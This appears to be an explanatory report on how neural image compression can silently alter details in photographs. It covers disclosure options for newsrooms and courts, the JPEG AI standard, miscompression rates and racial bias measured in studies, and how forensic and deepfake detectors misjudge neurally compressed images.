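# Disclosure and metadata rules for AI-processed images in photojournalism and forensic evidence

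## AI-processed photographs and the ways to disclose what was done to them

An AI-processed photograph is a picture of a real scene that a trained model has altered or re-encoded after capture. An AI-generated image, by contrast, shows a scene that no camera recorded. Phones, messaging services, editing programs and forensic laboratories all process photographs, and they increasingly use neural networks to reduce noise, sharpen, enlarge and compress them. Most of these changes are harmless, but some alter a detail that matters, and the altered picture can look as clean as the original. Newsrooms, courts and lawmakers therefore have to decide who should be told that a model has processed a photograph, and how. Compression is the hardest case because it runs automatically and most people do not think of it as a change to the picture.

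*When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented story. A photojournalist named Cassandre photographs the barriers, the police and the crowds heading for a protest in the Trocadéro district of Paris. She sends the pictures by messenger app to Tiresias, a colleague in London who is writing the article. He describes a small crowd and does not mention the police, and activists accuse them both of misrepresentation. Tiresias insists that he reported what he saw. When they compare his copies with her originals, they discover that the pictures changed on the way. Neural compression had removed people from the scene.

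The story is fictional, as Hofer and Böhme say, but the picture behind it is real. They ran a photograph of a Paris crowd through HiFiC, a neural compression system from the research literature. The compression removed the people on the grass and turned the crowd on the stairs into a black blur.

### What compression throws away

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and a colour pixel normally takes up 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue. At that rate, a 12-megapixel photograph takes up 36 megabytes. Lossy compression makes the file smaller by permanently discarding information, preferably information that the eye will not miss. The software that does this is called a codec. It consists of an encoder, which turns the picture into a compact file, and a decoder, which rebuilds a picture from that file. Engineers measure the amount of compression in bits per pixel, which is the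 size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of pixels.

The Paris photograph took up 1.25 bits per pixel as an ordinary JPEG and 0.17 with HiFiC. At those rates, a 12-megapixel picture would be about 1.9 megabytes as a JPEG and 255 kilobytes with HiFiC. The smaller file is attractive because people exchange billions of pictures a day through messaging apps.

JPEG dates from the early 1990s and still dominates the web. *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (Hofer, 2026) describes how it works. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at a lower resolution, and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from an even tone to very fine ripples. Each pattern has a coefficient that measures how strongly it appears in the block. The encoder divides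 each coefficient *c* by a table entry *q* and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by *q*, so it recovers *q* × round(*c*/*q*) instead of *c*.

Most of the loss happens in that rounding. If a coarse pattern has a coefficient of 83 and a table entry of 10, the encoder stores 8 and the decoder restores 80, which is close to the original. If a fine pattern has a coefficient of 20 and a table entry of 60, the encoder stores 0 and the decoder cannot recover the pattern. JPEG tables generally use larger entries for fine patterns because human eyes are less sensitive to them.

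This procedure also explains why JPEG damage is easy to see. The encoder handles each block separately, so after heavy rounding neighbouring blocks no longer match at their edges, and a grid of squares appears. The loss of fine patterns leaves blur, and sharp outlines acquire faint ripples, called ringing. Because the damage is visible, a careful viewer will not try to read a number plate that JPEG has ruined.

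Neural compression replaces the fixed patterns with networks trained on many photographs to encode and rebuild pictures. Where the file holds too little information, the decoder can synthesise plausible detail, so the picture looks sharp and has no visible blocks. Hofer and Böhme use "miscompression" for a detail whose meaning changes in the process. Hofer reports such changes in up to half of the reconstructed images, depending on the codec.

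Hofer and Böhme wrote that the technology was "not yet rolled out", but it is getting close to everyday devices. In 2025 the standards committee JPEG published JPEG AI, the first international image coding standard built on end-to-end learning. The committee says JPEG AI files are about 30 percent smaller than those made with the best conventional standards at the same perceived quality, and it has demonstrated the decoder on a Huawei phone. The standard's target applications include media distribution and visual surveillance, which supply news pictures and much evidence.

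Speed is no longer a good reason to doubt that learned image compression will reach phones. The codec in *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, a study from Apple (Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026), encoded a 12-megapixel photograph in 230 milliseconds on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and decoded it in 150. The codec in *PULSE* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is meant for much weaker hardware and decodes a 1080p image, about two megapixels, in 126 milliseconds on a single thread of an ordinary processor. Both are still research codecs rather than deployed ones.

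### Four places where a model can change a photograph

Processing starts inside the camera. A sensor measures the intensity of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of filters that lets each cell record only red, green or blue. Software calculates the missing two-thirds of the colour values, then adjusts the white balance, reduces noise and sharpens the image. Phones can also combine several exposures after one press of the button, producing a picture that corresponds to no single exposure. Apple tells developers that, since the iPhone 15, the default setting has fused several frames into one 12-megapixel image and then combined that with a 48-megapixel exposure for fine detail.

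Merging frames does not require a trained model, but more steps in the same processing chain now use one. Photographers who want control often save RAW files, which hold the sensor data before the camera makes its final adjustments. These files still need software to develop them, and Apple's new RAW engine for iOS 27 uses machine learning to bring out detail and reduce noise (Mendes, 2026, *iOS 27’s new RAW 9 engine promises to dramatically improve photo quality*). Pixelmator Pro and any outside app that relies on Apple's RAW software also use the engine (PetaPixel, 2026, *Apple’s RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade*). A photographer who chooses RAW to avoid automatic processing may therefore still pass the picture through a neural network.

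Cameras also compress images, and messaging apps and social networks compress them again each time they re-save the file. The sender and recipient don't choose the codec, and normally they don't see that it has run. Cassandre could have inspected her own copy for an hour and found nothing wrong.

Enhancement is a deliberate step, as when a picture editor enlarges a small photograph for print or a forensic analyst sharpens a dim frame from a surveillance camera. But a person who uses a trained model does not control every result. The model fills in detail that resembles its training examples, and a viewer cannot tell from the finished picture which strokes of a digit were in the recording and which the model added. Enhanced images can also affect witnesses' memories. Hofer and Böhme cite an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that looking at AI-enhanced images can alter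 a person's memory of a scene.

In generative editing, someone deliberately has a model create new content, for example to remove a bystander, extend a background or replace an object. This no longer takes special skill or software. Apple is bringing generative AI to the iPhone's built-in Photos app with iOS 27, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Camera Chief* (2026), which draws on an interview with Jon McCormack, the head of Apple's camera software.

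People choose enhancement and generative editing, while in-camera processing and compression mostly happen unseen, but both kinds of processing can mislead. Hofer defines processing as any change to the image that the sensor recorded, and manipulation as any processing that changes what the picture means, "whether intentional or unintentional". Even a crop can qualify as manipulation if it makes a police officer look aggressive by cutting out the danger the officer was responding to. By this definition, the Paris photograph counts as manipulated, although nobody edited it. A disclosure rule that covers only edits made by people will miss such a case. In Hofer and Böhme's user study, viewers tended to mistake changes of this kind for deliberate editing.

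### Five means of disclosure

The oldest way to disclose processing is the caption, the text that a newsroom prints with a picture. Anyone reading the page can see it, and it has room to explain exactly what was done to the picture, but it is lost when someone copies the picture elsewhere.

A visible label is a short notice or symbol on the picture or right beside it, which every viewer can see without tools. It has room for only a word or two, so it suits a wholly artificial picture better than a real one with a doubtful area. Hofer and Böhme want users always to be told when neural compression was used, because current technology cannot reliably identify which pictures contain errors as a result. A label disclosing neural compression would mean only that an otherwise authentic photograph may contain altered details.

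Metadata are text and codes stored in the image file with the pixels, such as the time, the camera model and the editing software. Picture desks, platforms and investigators can read them with suitable programs, but someone looking at a web page ordinarily doesn't see them. Apple already uses metadata to disclose edits. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac that removing even "a little detail" from a photograph updates the metadata so that others can check. His statement concerns edits the owner asked for. A cryptographic signature can also make later tampering with metadata detectable.

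A watermark here means a signal in an image's pixels that viewers do not notice and that only someone with the matching detector can read. Apple (2026) promised in its iPhone 18 Pro announcement to support the SynthID watermark through a software update later in the year, and said it would cover most edited images, depending on the edits.

A written processing record is a separate document in which the person who processed the picture lists each step, the software and its settings. Forensic analysts keep this record with the case file, where lawyers, opposing experts and the judge can read it, but the public usually cannot.

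### What newsrooms and courts need

A news photograph must not mislead readers about the event, for example about whether the crowd was large, whether the police were there, or what a sign said. Few readers want to know which noise filter a phone applied, and nearly every photograph would need a notice if newsrooms listed all such steps. Disclosure to readers can therefore be brief, provided that somebody in the newsroom has already checked that the photograph shows the event accurately.

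The person responsible for telling readers about a change needs to know about it before they do. Tiresias could not have warned his readers about a change he didn't know about. A notice in the messenger app would have reached him in time, and so would metadata, if the app had written any and he had opened it. A caption from Cassandre that gave her estimate of the crowd and mentioned the police might have helped more than either, because it would have contradicted the picture. It would not have explained the difference, but it would have given him a reason to telephone her.

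A court, by contrast, must be able to test how an exhibit came to look as it does, and an expert cannot do that with only a label reading "AI-processed". The expert needs the earliest available file, the order of the steps, and the programs, versions and settings, so that someone on the other side can repeat the work. Repeating it can be difficult with neural networks because, as Hofer notes, strictly identical results can be hard to achieve on different machines. Small details can also matter more in court. A reader can understand a street scene correctly even if one tattoo in it has changed shape, but in a criminal case that tattoo may be what identifies the suspect. And if a surveillance camera captured only one frame, the court cannot replace it, whereas an editor who distrusts a photograph can usually print another.

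Photojournalists and forensic examiners like to settle doubts about a picture by comparing it with its original, and camera makers have begun to help. The iPhone 18 Pro offers a mode called Reference Image, in which the sensor signs its data and Apple's servers develop them into an unalterable reference copy. Apple likens the copy to a digital negative and calls its authenticity features "vital for photojournalists". The mode is off by default, and 9to5Mac explains that pictures taken the normal way lack the information needed to authenticate them later. Even when an original exists, a comparison shows only that the two pictures differ, not why. Hofer and Böhme warn that in court, in the media or at an insurance company, people could mistake a codec's changes for tampering and accuse someone who altered nothing. To rule that out, an investigator would have to know which codec handled the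 file, and at present an ordinary sender has no reason to know that.

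## How neural compression changes details in a photograph

A neural codec goes through the same stages as JPEG, but trained networks do most of the work.

### The pipeline, step by step

The analysis network first turns the pixels into a latent representation, a stack of number grids, each much coarser than the picture. The network uses features learned during training instead of JPEG's 64 fixed wave patterns, and nobody knows exactly what a given number in the stack contributes to the finished picture. *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* (Esenlik, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack with 160 grids for brightness and 96 for colour.

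Quantisation then rounds the numbers, as in JPEG. For colour, JPEG AI predicts each value and rounds only the difference from the prediction. If the value is 7.3 and the prediction is 5.1, the difference is 2.2, so the file stores 2 and the decoder adds it to 5.1 to get 7.1. A JPEG file contains a table of divisors that shows how coarsely the encoder rounded. Neural codecs generally have no such table because the analysis network learns to scale its own output. Most therefore need a separately trained model for each quality setting.

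Entropy coding packs the rounded numbers into as few bits as possible without further loss. It gives short codes to likely values and long codes to unlikely ones. A value with probability *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits, so a value with a probability of one half takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand value takes about ten. JPEG uses fixed code tables for this step. Most neural codecs use an extra network, called a scale hyperprior, which estimates the probabilities for each picture and adds a compact summary to the file so that the decoder can compute the same estimates. Unusual content takes more bits to store, and training leads the encoder to reduce the bits it uses for such content.

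Finally, the synthesis network turns the numbers back into pixels. In HiFiC, the codec that emptied the Paris lawn, this network is the same kind of generator that produces artificial pictures. CDC, another research codec, uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the numbers in the file.

JPEG AI does not fully determine the picture a decoder produces from a file. The standard defines three synthesis networks, from a light one for weak devices to a heavy one for powerful hardware, and a decoder can use any of them on the same file unless the encoder restricts the choice. Esenlik and colleagues explain that the standard requires bit-for-bit agreement only up to the end of entropy decoding. After that, results may differ slightly. Two compliant devices can therefore show slightly different pictures from the same file, so a complete account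 of how a picture was made would have to name the decoder as well as the file.

### Why training rewards plausible detail

Engineers train all these networks together on a large collection of photographs by making one quantity as small as possible. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, give its basic form:

*D*(*x*, *x̂*) + *λR*(*ẑ*)

Here *x* is the original, *x̂* the reconstruction and *ẑ* the rounded latent representation. *D* measures distortion, usually as the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. *R* is the number of bits in the file, and *λ* sets how much weight *R* gets relative to *D*, so a high *λ* produces small files and poorer pictures.

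Generative codecs such as HiFiC add a term for realism, which gives, in simplified form:

*D*(*x*, *x̂*) + *λR*(*ẑ*) + *βP*(*x̂*)

*P* is a penalty for looking artificial, and *β* sets its weight. During HiFiC's training, a second network called a discriminator learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and the penalty rises when it identifies the reconstructions correctly. The codec also measures part of its distortion with a perceptual metric, which compares pictures by learned features such as edges and textures and allows individual pixels to differ more.

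A single pixel shows what the realism term does. Suppose the pixel is black (0) if a digit was an 8 and white (1) if it was a 6, the file no longer records which, and both are equally likely. If the decoder outputs mid-grey (0.5), the squared error is 0.25 in either case. If it outputs pure black or pure white, the error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. A codec trained only on squared error will therefore output grey, and the digit will look smudged. But sharp photographs rarely contain a grey smudge in a crisp numeral, so the realism term penalises it. Once that penalty, multiplied by *β*, exceeds the 0.25 difference in squared error, a clean stroke has the lower total loss, even though it will be wrong half the time.

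Accuracy and realism rarely conflict at high bitrates, because the file still records which digit was in the photograph. At low bitrates, the most accurate guess is a blur, and a codec trained for realism has to replace it with plausible detail that the file doesn't record.

### An eight-digit number at 0.46 bits per pixel

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, found that neural compression changed a printed number in a standard test photograph. They used HiFiC, a neural method, to compress the 4.1-megabyte lossless original to 159 kilobytes, or 0.46 bits per pixel. They also made a JPEG of almost the same size, 158 kilobytes. The number is 2264-7668 in the original but 2254-7664 in the HiFiC version, where the digits are clean and legible. Google's character recognition software also read the altered number. In the JPEG version, the digits are visibly damaged and hard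 to read.

The two files are the same size, and neither reliably preserves the number. An editor who sees the JPEG knows to ask for a better copy, but the HiFiC version gives no reason to ask. The setting was not extreme, since the highest of HiFiC's three quality levels targets 0.45 bits per pixel.

In 2013, years before neural codecs reached phones, the German researcher David Kriesel discovered a similar error in certain Xerox copiers, which changed numbers in the documents they scanned, swapping sixes and eights. On one building plan, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, a room dimension changed from 21.11 to 14.13 metres. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel says he gave the company plenty of time before he went public.

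The Xerox machines used a compression method called JBIG2, which cuts a page into small patches, groups those that look alike, and stores one patch for each group. Graham Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* quotes Kriesel's explanation that the machines reused a patch whenever the resulting error was not "too high". If a 6 looked enough like an 8 elsewhere on the page, the machine replaced it with a sharp copy of that 8.

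The Xerox error looks just like a miscompression to someone reading the page, but its cause is different. The scanner copied the wrong patch from the same document because of a programming error, which Xerox could correct. A neural decoder instead computes the strokes of a digit from weights learned in training, so there is no single faulty line of code to repair. Hofer therefore calls miscompression a systematic limitation of learned compression. Miscompression also affects much more than repeated characters on a page, because a network can just as well alter a face, a flag or a brake light.

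The Xerox case also shows that a manufacturer's assurance may be unreliable. Xerox first said that nobody would see the fault at the factory settings. Kriesel reproduced it at those settings, and the company then confirmed his finding, as Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* records. Xerox's first statement had misled users who relied on it about documents they had already scanned.

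### Three types of change and a warning flag

To sort such errors, Hofer and Böhme ran five neural codecs on three standard collections of test photographs and inspected 552 reconstructions by eye. They count an error as a miscompression if it changes the meaning of a detail, so that a person would describe the detail differently after compression. This test leaves out altered textures that nobody would mention. It also depends on the observer, because someone who does not recognise a religious symbol will not notice its loss.

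They distinguish three types by what happens to the image signal:

- **Amplitude.** A detail loses or gains brightness, colour or fine structure. A car's brake lights no longer appear lit, a glowing watch display looks switched off, and the cross vanishes from a church tower. Tattoos, birthmarks and eye colours are also vulnerable.
- **Geometry.** A detail shifts, turns, stretches or loses its outline. A French flag comes to look like graffiti on the wall behind it, and a fallen leaf looks like a crack in the floor. A changed shadow can suggest that an object stood somewhere else.
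- **Shape.** A contour turns into a different one. An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6. Green arrows in a traffic light become round lights, which normally tell drivers that they may go in any direction.

Many real cases combine several types, and any of them can also carry a high-impact flag called "symbol". This flag marks changes to signs with an agreed meaning, such as letters, numerals, gestures, logos, wedding rings and religious jewellery. A tiny change in the signal can reverse a symbol's meaning. A leaf that looks like a crack is probably harmless, but a missing piece of religious jewellery could cause a quarrel.

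The flag is more useful than the three types for deciding what to disclose. Whether a digit faded or bent matters to an engineer, but an editor or a lawyer needs to know to check numerals, insignia and traffic signals against the original. Hofer and Böhme found that pictures of one large object against a plain background were less susceptible to these changes. They also noticed that CDC tends to destroy text visibly, which is safer than replacing it with different text that looks correct.

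### How often it happens

Hand-picked examples cannot show how common the problem is, so Hofer and Böhme (2025) built a dataset called SCLIC, described in *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*. They started with 2,491 uncompressed photographs from three benchmark collections. Two researchers independently removed 912 that showed only large, close objects or had no content whose meaning could plausibly change, such as people, text, vehicles, buildings, shadows or reflections. The remaining 1,563 were compressed with six codecs at two settings, and each codec processed either half of the pictures or all of them.

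Over ten months, three trained student assistants viewed 10,828 of the reconstructions. They could switch between original and reconstruction, zoom in, and display the differences as a colour map, and they drew a box around every miscompression they found. Following a decision tree, they marked a changed object only if it carried meaning and the picture gave no hint of the change, or if the surrounding area looked good enough that a viewer would not expect a change. For example, a number plate in an obviously ruined corner of a picture did not count. They made 18,019 annotations in total.

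The table gives the percentage of viewed reconstructions in which the assistants found at least one miscompression.

| Codec | Distinctive feature | Low setting (about 0.25 bits per pixel) | High setting (about 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, version 1 | trained on squared pixel error | 47.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperprior, version 2 | trained on structural similarity | 53.6 | 15.2 |
| HiFiC | generator trained against a discriminator | 69.2 | 23.9 |
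| STF | transformer networks | 62.8 | 25.7 |
| CDC | diffusion decoder | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| JPEG AI | software for the draft standard | 64.5 | 16.5 |

Every codec produced miscompressions, and Hofer's figure of "up to half" of images is closer to an average than a maximum. At the low setting, four of the six codecs miscompressed more than half of the images, and the rate across all pictures viewed was about 60 percent. At the high setting, the overall rate was about 18 percent.

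Hofer and Böhme left out the pictures least likely to be affected, which pushes these rates up. But even if none of the 912 rejected photographs would have suffered a miscompression, the rate for the whole collection would still be roughly 38 percent at the low setting and 12 percent at the high one. The researchers also shrank large photographs to at most 2,304 pixels on the longer side, so a distant face covers fewer pixels in SCLIC than in a full-size phone picture and is probably easier to damage.

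The assistants had to judge what counted as a change of meaning, and they often disagreed. When all three worked on the same two batches of 25 pictures, they agreed in 58 percent of cases on whether a picture contained any miscompression. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate. The difference between the two settings is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the ranking of the codecs is unreliable. For instance, HiFiC looks worst at the low setting, but that version aimed for only 0.14 bits per pixel, far fewer than the other codecs.

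Using more bits reduces miscompressions but doesn't eliminate them. At the high setting, about one in six JPEG AI pictures still contained miscompressions, with an average of 3.9 in each affected picture. SCLIC was not designed to cover rates like the 1.25 bits per pixel of the ordinary JPEG in the Paris example, so it cannot show how rare the errors would become if an app used neural compression to improve quality rather than save data.

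The altered areas are small, typically around 0.1 percent of the pixels, but small areas can be important. Hofer and Böhme cite the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when a bystander's phone picture helped the police identify a suspect even though the relevant part made up only 0.2 percent of the image.

### Faces that change with the bitrate

Neural compression can alter the faces of some groups more than others. Qiu and colleagues trained neural codecs to compress faces to very small files, then compared the results for four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian in the test data. As the bitrate fell, African faces became lighter, while the other groups' faces changed less.

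To measure this, Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise six features, such as skin type, eye type and nose type, and ran them on the reconstructions. They defined bias as the largest difference in a classifier's accuracy between any two groups. If a classifier correctly recognised skin type in 90 percent of one group's faces but only 60 percent of another's, the bias would be 30 percentage points. All nine codecs and variants showed racial bias, but not in the same features. Unlike HiFiC, the diffusion codecs severely altered the skin type of African faces. Hofer and Böhme, summarising the same study, note that the generator-based approach showed the strongest bias for eye type.

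The usual quality measures detected almost none of this. One score based on pixel error and another based on structural similarity gave nearly identical curves for all groups. A manufacturer could therefore test a codec thoroughly with these measures and ship it without learning that it lightens some people's skin.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether unbalanced training data caused the bias by using a racially balanced set, which reduced it in some cases but not others. Part of the measured effect came from the classifiers, whose errors on blurred pictures vary with skin colour, but human annotators confirmed that the compression had altered features. The codecs in this study specialised in faces and ran at rates down to 0.01 bits per pixel, so the results don't predict what a phone's general-purpose codec would do to a press photograph. They do show that a description such as "light-skinned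 man" could result from a change made by the codec, which matters a great deal when police use the description to look for someone.

### JPEG AI in late 2026

Whether neural compression affects ordinary photographs depends largely on JPEG AI, the standard most likely to bring it to phones. The texts of the standard's five parts are nearly finished. The core codec came out in 2025. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the file format in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026) and the profiles, which define what each class of decoder must handle, on 26 June. According to JPEG, the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, has published the reference software, but the ISO/IEC edition was still in production in mid-2026. A preliminary edition of the ITU's *Recommendation T.840.4* (2026), which sets out how to test whether a product complies with the standard, has been in force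 since June.

Esenlik and colleagues cite tests of JPEG AI in which a smartphone already on sale decoded a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in under 20 milliseconds. They also cite a test that took about 190 milliseconds for a 4K image. The tests used early implementations that were far less optimised than a finished product would be.

In February 2026 Hofer knew of no user device that had adopted JPEG AI, although committee members had signalled in talks that they wanted phones to support it. The committee's later reports describe experiments instead of products. JPEG (2026) reported in April on energy use and on efforts to make different machines produce identical pictures. By July, according to Pinheiro in *JPEG Column*, this work had covered one part of one encoder, and the remaining components were to follow. The committee also began a systematic evaluation of the codec, with a new dataset,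 quality comparisons and measurements of how much computation it requires. The tasks Pinheiro lists do not include counting how often compression changes a picture's meaning, which would be a sensible addition.

Plans for the next version of JPEG AI raise a further difficulty for disclosure. Ascenso, Alshina and Karabutov (2025), in *JPEG AI*, describe a format whose compressed files can be used directly for other tasks, including noise reduction, upscaling, low-light enhancement and inpainting (filling in missing areas). They note that people often view distributed pictures after software has reduced noise, raised the resolution or corrected colours. Version 2 is to cover such processing. A decoder could then decompress and enhance a picture in a single operation, which would make it hard to apply a rule that exempts compression but requires disclosure of enhancement.

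### What codec designers can do

The simplest remedy is to use more bits, but this reduces the file-size savings that make neural compression attractive. JPEG AI also supports region-of-interest coding, which lets the encoder round less coarsely in chosen areas, such as a face or a street sign. But a person or program must choose those areas first, and Hofer and Böhme found that miscompressions appear seemingly at random. Giving text extra protection seems feasible, and researchers have built codecs that do so for screenshots. Hofer and Böhme want to see the approach tested on photographs, where a number may be at an angle, in shadow or on a moving vehicle.

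The sender's device could also check whether compression has changed a photograph's meaning. It still has the original while compressing, so it can decode the new file, compare the two pictures and, if the meaning has changed, use more bits or attach a warning. This is the best moment to catch an error, since the recipient never sees the original. The comparison needs software that can tell a changed meaning from a harmless deviation, and Hofer offers SCLIC as training material. But if three trained people often disagree about what counts as a changed meaning, a detector trained on their annotations will reflect that disagreement. With JPEG AI, the sender's phone might check the picture from one synthesis network while the recipient's device uses another, so the recipient would see a slightly different picture from the one checked.

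Designers can also let the recipient control realism by training a decoder that accepts *β* as a setting, rather than fixing it during training. The same file can then yield either a sharp, realistic picture or a softer one that stays closer to the recorded data. In the example of the 6 and the 8, the softer version would show the grey smudge. A picture editor could open both versions and treat any detail that appears only in the realistic one as suspect. JPEG AI's three synthesis networks don't offer this choice, because they trade picture quality against computing effort.

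Such a control would be useful in a newsroom or a forensic laboratory, but it cannot restore a digit that the encoder discarded. Even a decoder designed for fidelity can change details. The first hyperprior codec in the table, which was trained on squared pixel error and has no generative component, produced miscompressions in 47.4 percent of the pictures at the low setting. At the high setting its rate fell to 3.2 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for the version trained on structural similarity, although Hofer and Böhme caution that a higher bitrate may explain part of its good result. The control also works only while the neural file exists. If a messaging app decodes the picture with the realistic setting and saves it as an ordinary JPEG, the recipient gets only the sharp version and cannot turn the realism down.

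## What forensic software makes of neurally compressed images

A recipient who has only the re-saved JPEG can still examine it with forensic software, which looks for patterns too faint to see. The results depend on the developers' assumptions about compression, many of which don't hold for neural codecs.

### How software infers what happened to a picture

Hofer uses "trace" to mean a detectable pattern that an investigator can attribute to one step in a picture's history. Some traces are in the file but not in the picture itself. Cameras and editing programs often use their own JPEG rounding tables, so the table in a file can point to the device or program that saved it. WhatsApp and Instagram each store JPEG data in a distinctive order, which can show that a picture passed through one of them.

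Other traces are in the picture data, and one of the most useful comes from saving a JPEG twice. If a camera saves a photograph with a table entry of 5 for one of the wave patterns, every decoded coefficient for that pattern is a multiple of 5. If an editing program then saves the picture again with a table entry of 3, it divides 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 by 3 and rounds to get 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. This leaves out 1, 4, 6 and 9. In a real file those values are rare rather than absent, because the program also rounds the pixel values between decoding and saving, but software can still detect the gaps.

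Anyone who crops a photograph saves it a second time, so double compression is innocent in itself. It becomes suspicious when part of the picture lacks the gaps it leaves. If someone pasted in a face that had never gone through the camera's first compression, the gaps will be missing there, and software can mark the area on a map.

A neural codec makes forensic methods based on JPEG traces less reliable because its decoder computes every pixel anew. The codec doesn't use JPEG's 8 by 8 pixel blocks and usually has no quantization table. The gaps that earlier JPEG compression left in the image's frequency values therefore fade, and unfamiliar patterns from the decoder's neural network replace them. If an app then saves the result as a JPEG, the quantization table in the file describes only that last save.

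Converting old JPEGs to JPEG AI could also remove forensic traces. *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (2026), which suggests that this conversion could be the main storage task in JPEG AI's early days, compares two ways of dealing with the damage JPEG has already done. Engineers can clean the picture first with a separate network, which makes the process about 29 times slower, or train the codec itself to compensate. Either method should produce a better-looking picture, but investigators use the damage it removes to reconstruct the picture's past.

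### Genuine photographs that look fake, and forgeries that pass

Berthet and Dugelay (2022), in *AI-based compression*, were the first to test whether such a codec could defeat a forgery detector by accident. They used the best JPEG-based detector they could find and CASIA v2, a public collection of forged pictures. Some of the pictures are splices, which combine parts of different photographs, and others duplicate an area within one photograph. They recompressed the pictures with an AI codec and with JPEG at several quality levels. At similar image quality, the AI codec reduced the detector's performance at least twice as much as JPEG did. A forger who knows nothing about forensics could therefore benefit just by sending a picture through an app that uses such a codec.

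Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2025), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, ran similar tests with JPEG AI and also tested detectors of AI-generated images. Several of these detectors use ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. One came in two versions, trained with either a few or about half of the pictures blurred and JPEG-compressed, so that it would learn to handle ordinary loss of quality. Another kept the full resolution in its first layer to preserve fine traces. A third had the same design as the second but was trained on images made by latent diffusion, a common image-generation technique, instead of ProGAN, an older generator.

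Cannas and colleagues compressed genuine photographs with JPEG AI at increasing strength and compared each detector's scores before and after. They found that detectors can mistake the compressed photographs for deepfakes. When they compressed spliced pictures with JPEG AI, the maps meant to mark the inserted area no longer separated it from the genuine part. The codec can therefore cast suspicion on an honest photographer or help a forger avoid detection. Hofer cites a second study, by Ragaglia and colleagues, that also found deepfake detectors misclassifying genuine photographs after neural compression.

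The false alarms occur because latent diffusion generators and neural codecs produce pixels in a similar way. A generator creates a compact grid of numbers, then uses a decoder network to turn the grid into pixels. A codec ends with the same kind of step, although its numbers come from a real photograph. A detector that responds to traces of the decoder will therefore respond to both kinds of image.

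In a hypothetical example, a picture desk checks 1,000 photographs, ten of them generated, with a detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. The desk gets 29 alarms, nine of them correct. If a popular app then adopts a codec that raises the false-alarm rate to 30 percent, the desk gets 306 alarms, of which still only nine are correct, so an alarm is hardly worth following up.

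### Detectors that recognise the compression

Some detectors are unreliable because they have learned to recognise compression as much as generation. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its developers found this suspicious, so they converted the generated test pictures to WebP, the format of the real ones, and the score fell to 0.7254. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of alarms were correct, the detector caught every generated picture before the conversion and 34 percent afterwards. Most of the original score had come from telling file formats apart. The second comparison was still flawed because the real pictures carried traces of an earlier re-encoding.

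*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar flaw in a test set of real and artificial faces. Among the 250 pictures checked from each group, every real face had the same JPEG quantization table and every artificial face had a different one. A program could have sorted these pictures perfectly from the file header alone. A detector trained on material like this could do well on it without learning what a generated face looks like, and its response to an unfamiliar codec is unpredictable.

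Everyday image handling also interferes with the detectors. *Déjà VAE* (2026) examines methods that look for traces of an autoencoder, the paired encoder and decoder networks used in neural codecs and many image generators. A mild blur, or a single resize followed by saving as a JPEG, lowered the trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. Most pictures that reach a newsroom through social media have undergone similar processing.

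Retraining detectors on damaged pictures helps to some extent. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that heavy JPEG compression cut one detector's accuracy from 86.2 to 52.3 percent, which is close to guessing if half the pictures are fake. Its proposed training method raised accuracy under JPEG compression by 15.7 to 17.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on undamaged pictures by only 0.9 points. Developers could add JPEG AI to the kinds of damage used in training, but this may be harder because the traces of a neural codec, unlike blocks and blur, resemble a generator's output. A detector that learns to ignore those traces might also miss some generated pictures.

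### An ordinary JPEG encoder causes similar trouble

Forensic software can fail on a new codec even when the codec uses no neural network. Mozjpeg is a conventional JPEG encoder that Mozilla designed for web publishers, and two Meta employees told Hofer that Meta uses it across its services. It makes files smaller by changing some values after rounding them. JPEG needs four bits for the value 8 but only three for 7, so mozjpeg stores 7 instead of 8 wherever the saving outweighs the extra distortion.

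The changes mozjpeg makes are invisible to viewers but show up in the statistics of the image's coefficients. In an ordinary photograph, small values are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. After mozjpeg, values such as 3, 7 and 15 are too frequent, and 4, 8 and 16 are too rare. Hofer measured changes in about 10 to 18 percent of the coefficients, excluding those that record a block's average.

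She then tested three detectors that look for messages hidden in pictures, a task that depends on the same statistics. They were trained on pictures made with libjpeg-turbo, a widely used encoder that does not make these changes. On pictures from that encoder with no hidden messages, their false alarm rates were 1, 4 and 8 percent. When mozjpeg compressed the same pictures, the rates rose to 99, 43 and 94 percent.

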